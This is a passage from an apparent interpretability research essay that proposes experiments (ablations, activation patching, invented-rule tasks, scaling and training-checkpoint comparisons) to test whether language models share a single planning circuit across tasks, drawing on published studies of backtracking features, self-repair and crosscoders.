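The best evidence for a shared part concerns the decision to stop or keep going. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer. For each of five datasets, they subtracted the average activity for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a direction. Within each model, the five directions were very similar, with a cosine of at least 0.85 (1 would mean identical).

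Some of that similarity could come from using the same rating question every time, but the directions also worked across datasets. Each model's best direction came from maths questions and also changed the probability of backtracking on science and general knowledge questions. Steering towards confidence after a proposed answer reduced the number of further proposals by about four, and steering away from it increased the number by almost five, with little effect on accuracy.

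Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, got a similar result with features for reflection and backtracking. They found the features in text about maths problems, and the same features increased or reduced reflection and backtracking across the tasks they tested.

Features that help with the reasoning itself transfer less clearly. When Li and colleagues amplified neurons they had located with maths problems, a small model's score on a programming test rose from 11.6% to 21.3%. Amplifying neurons located with programming problems raised its score on commonsense questions only from 21.1% to 22.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Li and colleagues also found a feature that is most active on phrases like "Let's start with the first step". They associate it with planning, but it could just as well represent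 the wording.

There is decent evidence that models use the same signal for backtracking across domains, but very little that they use the same machinery for setting goals. A model might write "that won't work" both when a sum is too high and when a museum is closed on the day of a planned visit. The same activation direction could trigger backtracking in both cases, even if separate circuits detected the problem and generated the next option to try.

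### What broad competence leaves open

A model that plans well in many domains may have a single planner or many separate ones. If it reasons in writing, the general procedure could also exist only in the text, with various narrow circuits carrying out the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are consistent with all three possibilities.

Failures to transfer are ambiguous as well. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums written in digits with the same sums in words. When a model didn't use its circuit for digits on a problem in words, it almost always got the problem wrong, so success in the new format is good evidence of a shared circuit for arithmetic. But the model sometimes used that circuit and still failed, so failure is weak evidence that the circuits are separate.

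Planning probably doesn't follow the first half of that rule. A sum in words requires the same addition as a sum in digits, so a model gains little from learning a second method. Planning a delivery and planning a proof may share no such operation, so a model trained extensively on both could become good at each without developing a shared circuit.

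## What observations would show that planners had merged

Test scores alone can't show whether a model has one planner or many, so evidence of a merger has to come from experiments inside the network. Three hypotheses cover the main possibilities. If a model has separate planners, each planning task has its own circuit, and the circuits may work quite differently. If it has a shared motif, the circuits have different parts but follow the same steps. If it has a shared planner, one set of parts plans for all the tasks.

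These hypotheses predict different results in five experiments:

| Experiment | Separate planners | Shared motif, separate parts | Shared planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the planner found on task A and measure planning on task B | B is unharmed | B is unharmed | B suffers too |
| Copy a goal from A into B | Little effect | B may adopt the goal if both circuits represent goals alike | B adopts the goal, and its earlier steps change to fit |
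| Try a kind of planning absent from training | The model fails | The model fails | The model succeeds if it can represent the goal |
| Repeat the ablation at several sizes | Damage stays within one task | Damage stays within one task, though the circuits may look more alike | Damage spreads to other tasks above some size |
| Follow one model through training | Each ability has its own schedule | Each ability has its own schedule | Separate circuits converge, and abilities improve together |

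For the last two experiments, the right-hand column describes a merger, in which small or partly trained models have separate planners and larger or fully trained ones share one.

Separate planners and a shared motif would produce almost the same observations, because the tasks use different parts of the network in both cases. To tell which is present, researchers have to trace the circuits and compare their steps.

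Planning may also rely on a mixture of separate and shared circuits. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) worked out in advance what results to expect from such a mixture in a simpler behaviour. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. For each of 19 relations, such as country and capital, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for 80 attention heads whose ablation reduced this distraction, then ablated those heads on the other relations. If the mechanisms are separate, the ablation should help little beyond the original relation. If one fully general mechanism is responsible, it should help equally on every relation. With a mixture, the benefit should shrink as the relations become less alike.

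The results fit a mixture of shared and separate parts. On a scale where 1 means undoing all the harm from the distraction, the heads found for one relation scored 0.51 above average on that relation, 0.07 above average on related ones, and 0.05 below average on unrelated ones. But heads found by searching all the relations together worked slightly better overall than each relation's own heads, so much of the mechanism must be shared. Planners could likewise share the parts that prepare for a target word but have separate parts that choose it.

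### Ablating one task's planner

Suppose researchers find a planner by studying sentences where the model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. They ablate it and test the model on two other kinds of planning: writing "is" because the number 1 is coming, and writing a comma in a program because another argument has to follow.

This experiment needs two controls. The first ablates a matched set of random parts. The second tests a skill that uses the same knowledge without planning, such as giving the number after the experimenter has already written "there is". If the model can no longer compute that one dog is left, its failure to write "is" doesn't show that its planner is broken.

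The table gives drops in accuracy, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Random parts | Separate planners | Shared motif | Shared planner | General-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an" before a noun (where the planner was found) | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| "is" before a number | 3 | 5 | 4 | 48 | 57 |
| A comma before an argument | 5 | 4 | 6 | 45 | 62 |
| The number after "there is" (no planning) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 55 |

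The last column shows what would happen if the supposed planner were really a set of parts needed for nearly everything. It looks much like a shared planner until the bottom row. One way to combine the controls is to calculate

$$E_B = (d_B - r_B) - (d_0 - r_0),$$

where $d_B$ and $r_B$ are the drops on planning task $B$ after ablating the planner and the random parts, and $d_0$ and $r_0$ are the same drops on the skill without planning. For the verb task, a shared planner gives $(48-3)-(6-4)=43$ points, general-purpose parts give 3, and separate planners give 1.

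Researchers should also run the reverse experiment, ablating the planner found on verbs and testing the model on articles, because damage in only one direction, like one-way transfer, is weaker evidence of a single mechanism. The parts they ablate must serve many target words.

If the circuits for two tasks overlap, ablating their shared parts separately from the rest can show which parts matter to both. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks, none of which tests latent planning. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks, so those parts were fairly specific. For each of the other five tasks, removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks nearly as much as on the task itself, or more. Parts that appear in only one task's circuit can therefore still matter to other tasks.

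A claim that planners are separate also needs an estimate of the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. Makou and colleagues calculated that their study of copying had an 80% chance of detecting a specialised advantage as small as 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. An experiment on planning with a few dozen prompts could miss much larger effects.

### Moving a goal from one task to another

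Patching can also test what a piece of activity represents. In an interchange intervention, researchers predict how the output should change if the activity they copy represents a particular variable, such as a goal, and then check whether the output changes that way.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, copied a model's activity between prompts that requested information. For example, they copied middle-layer activity at the last token from a prompt asking for the city in one story into a prompt asking a different question about another story. The model then named the city in the second story, so the copied activity carried the request but not the answer.

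Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including translation, factual recall and code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept more than 70% of its normal probability. This is good evidence that models of very different sizes represent a request separately from the text it applies to. But they designed their datasets for swaps within a task, so finding the same separation in translation and in code may only mean that the tasks share a motif.

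The filter heads found by Sen Sharma and colleagues come closer, because a description such as "is a fruit" could move between some tasks. The researchers also tested how the model matches the description to an item by copying in the description, then swapping the attention keys of the matching item and an unrelated one. The model then chose the unrelated item 78% of the time, as their account of these heads predicts.

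Choosing an item from a list doesn't require the model to prepare anything, though, so a test of planning also has to check the words before the target word. Suppose a model is about to end a couplet on "accountant". Researchers copy the activity that represents this target into the prompt "Someone who lends money at a bank is", which the model would normally continue with "a banker". If it writes "an accountant", the earlier word has changed to fit the new target, whereas "a accountant" would mean that only the target has transferred.

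Even this result wouldn't prove that the tasks share a planner. The circuit for articles might recognise the same feature for "accountant" but have its own way of getting from it to "an". To check this, researchers could repeat the swap while holding the suspected shared parts at their normal activity. If the model goes back to writing "a", those parts are needed to choose the article. They would then have to show that the same parts also help build up to the rhyme in couplets.

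Researchers have run only part of this experiment. Hanna and Ameisen took features from couplets and boosted them while the model was writing prose. The model sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the target word, but they did not identify which parts of the model made the phrase fit.

A failed transfer can also mislead, especially if researchers move the activity of only one part. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that changing a single filter head often did not alter the answer, because other heads could counteract it. They therefore used an optimisation method to choose a set of heads to change together.

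### A kind of planning absent from training

A shared planner should be able to help with a new task as soon as the model can supply it with that task's goal. It is hard to be sure that any natural task is new to a large language model, since the training text may contain something similar. Researchers could instead train small models on text from which they have removed one kind of planning, or test a model on a task based on an invented rule.

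For example, a prompt could state that in a made-up dialect, "dax" comes before the name of any animal that lays eggs and "blick" comes before the name of any other animal. The correct completion of "The largest living bird is" would then be "dax ostrich", so the model has to choose "dax" before it writes "ostrich", just as it has to choose "an" before "accountant".

A wrong answer could mean that the model failed to learn the rule or identify the bird. To check, researchers would ask it to name the bird, and separately to choose between "dax" and "blick" after seeing the bird's name. If it can do both but still chooses the wrong word when the word comes before the name, it probably can't plan with the new rule.

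If ablating the planner found on "an" also ruins the choice of "dax", the model has reused that planner. Because the two tasks are so similar, this would show only that the planner works for choosing a small word before a noun. A stronger test would use a new task that needs a different kind of planning, such as arranging several steps of a program.

Most published tests on new tasks have measured performance without tracing the planner. Belcamino and colleagues' model, for instance, failed completely in unfamiliar planning domains, but this may be because it interpreted them incorrectly rather than because it lacked a general planner.

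### Measuring the range of goals

A planner used for every task in these experiments might still accept only single words as goals. To measure its range, researchers would give it many different goals and record how often it reaches each one.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to find cheese. They found 11 groups of activations that track the cheese's location. Each group is a grid laid out like the maze, so setting one value to a large number can make the network head for the corresponding square, as if the cheese were there.

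They repeated this for every square in a maze and scored how readily the network took the direct path to it. If the network takes the correct step with probability $p_t$ at each point on a path of $n$ steps, the score is

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring badly just because reaching them takes more steps. A network that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on a path of any length.

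In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one group gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 groups gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track it in other ways. Squares were harder to target the further they were from the route to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. The goals the network can be given therefore depend partly on its training.

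The same approach could work for a language model. For each goal $g$, researchers would measure how often the model reaches it normally ($p_{\text{normal}}$), after they insert the goal into the planner ($p_{\text{inserted}}$), and when the prompt simply asks for it ($p_{\text{asked}}$). The share of the possible improvement that the planner delivers is

$$\frac{p_{\text{inserted}}(g) - p_{\text{normal}}(g)}{p_{\text{asked}}(g) - p_{\text{normal}}(g)}.$$

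The goals could range from single nouns to whole phrases to outcomes such as a program that passes a test or a win at chess. A planner that scores well on nouns and near zero on everything else is a shared planner only for words. For the more ambitious goals, the model would have to answer without written reasoning, because otherwise it could plan in its text. A low score could also mean that researchers inserted the goal in the wrong form, so the measurement gives a lower limit on the range of goals the planner can handle.

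### Comparing models of different sizes

Researchers would test whether planners merge as models grow by repeating the ablation and transfer experiments on several models of different sizes from one family. Other differences between the models could easily produce a false trend.

Comparing models of different sizes is difficult because larger models succeed at more tasks. Of the five Qwen-3 models whose circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced, the two smallest never chose "an". Ablation can't reduce an accuracy of zero, so damage to this task would appear only in larger models even if all five had the same shared parts. Using only prompts that every model gets right would help. Researchers could also measure changes in the probability of "an" relative to "a", which can fall even when the model already prefers "a".

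Interpretability tools can also work better at some model sizes than at others. Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters but not for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they could study only that model's behaviour. A poor transcoder might also miss features that two tasks share, making their planners look separate. Researchers can check how much of the model's behaviour the traced features reproduce at each size, and repeat the comparison with attention heads, which need no transcoder. Ma and Rui could compare 14 models partly because they used only probes and patching, but they studied a single planning task.

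Backup circuits are harder to deal with. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that later parts of a model often compensate when an attention head is ablated. This happens in many model families and sizes, but the amount of compensation varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds the loss.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that compensation also changes with size. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which the model has to answer "Mary". In six Pythia models, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve "Mary" to remove about 0.8 from its lead over "John", measured in the model's raw scores. They then checked how much of that lead was actually lost:

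| Pythia model | Support removed | Lead lost | Lead lost with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative number means the lead grew. The three smaller models compensated for all the damage, while in the three larger ones the lead fell by more than half of the support removed. This is partly because some heads normally suppress the predicted name. They suppress it strongly in the smallest model, so reducing that suppression can restore much of the lost lead, but in the largest model they have little effect to begin with.

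For the last column, Gupta and colleagues held the main compensating heads at their normal activity. The smaller models then also lost more than half of the support that the ablation removed, which shows that the ablated heads had mattered.

Differences in how well models compensate for ablation could produce false evidence of a merger. Suppose a few parts of the planner for "an" also help with "is", to the same extent at every model size. A small model might compensate so well that ablating the planner appears to leave "is" unharmed, while a large model shows clear damage. The planners would then seem to merge as models grow, even though the amount they share had not changed.

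Researchers should remove the same amount of support from each model, since the same number of heads can contribute very different amounts. They should also repeat the experiment while preventing other components from compensating for the removed heads. Gupta and colleagues studied only one retrieval task in detail, so planning circuits may not show the same trend.

Tasks can also share a way of answering without sharing a way of planning. A possible example comes from *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), which used a dataset of positive and negative film reviews to locate attention heads that help models recognise a task from examples in the prompt. In three Llama models, ablating these heads cut accuracy to near zero on three other datasets and reduced it less on two more. All of these tasks involve picking a label, so they might share the heads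 because of their format and not their content.

Two planning tasks that both require a short answer after "is" could look connected only because they share that format. A useful control is a prompt with the same format that requires no planning, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. The number remaining is". If ablating the supposed planner harms the answer to this prompt as much as it harms the choice between "is" and "are", the shared parts probably aren't doing the planning.

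### Following planners through training

Tracking one model through training avoids the differences between separately trained models. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) did this with multilingual models in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studying two BLOOM models and a smaller model of their own. For each language, they scored how well each MLP neuron's activity picked out sentences containing each of 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake". In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the scores for different languages were weakly related after 1,000 training steps but much more alike after 400,000.

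They also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. Late in training, they used Spanish text to find neurons for a concept, then activated those neurons while the model wrote. The model produced English text about the concept, so the neurons were not tied to Spanish. An equivalent experiment on planning would be to find the parts of the model that prepare for a target word in couplets, then test at each checkpoint whether they can do the same for articles.

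Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would make features hard to match over time. *Crosscoding Through Time* solves this with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once. If $x_c$ is the activity in checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}.$$

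The features $f$ are common to all the checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own weights for reading and reconstructing its activity. To see when a feature matters, the study estimates how much ablating it would change the model's preference for the right answer. If that effect is $I_1$ at an early checkpoint and $I_2$ at a later one, the score is

$$\frac{|I_2|}{|I_1| + |I_2|}.$$

A score near 0 means the feature matters mainly at the early checkpoint, and a score near 1 means it matters mainly at the later one. Researchers could look for merging planners by calculating the effects separately for each planning task. A feature that at first matters only for "an" and later also for "is" would be a candidate for a shared part. The crosscoders in this study covered only one middle layer, so tracing a whole planner would take more of them.

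If two kinds of planning improved at the same time, that would be weaker evidence of a merger. Both might improve simply because the model is learning more words, so researchers would need to compare them with skills that don't involve planning. Circuits could also merge without any visible improvement. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, OLMo-1B's accuracy on grammar mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens of training, but its internal activity kept changing up to 3 trillion. Researchers would therefore have to keep running the ablation experiment after the scores stop rising.

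Finally, a shared planner can appear without replacing the older circuits. If researchers ablate the shared planner in the finished model and the early circuit for "an" takes over, the model has kept the narrow circuit as a backup. For full consolidation, the narrow circuit should no longer be able to do the task.
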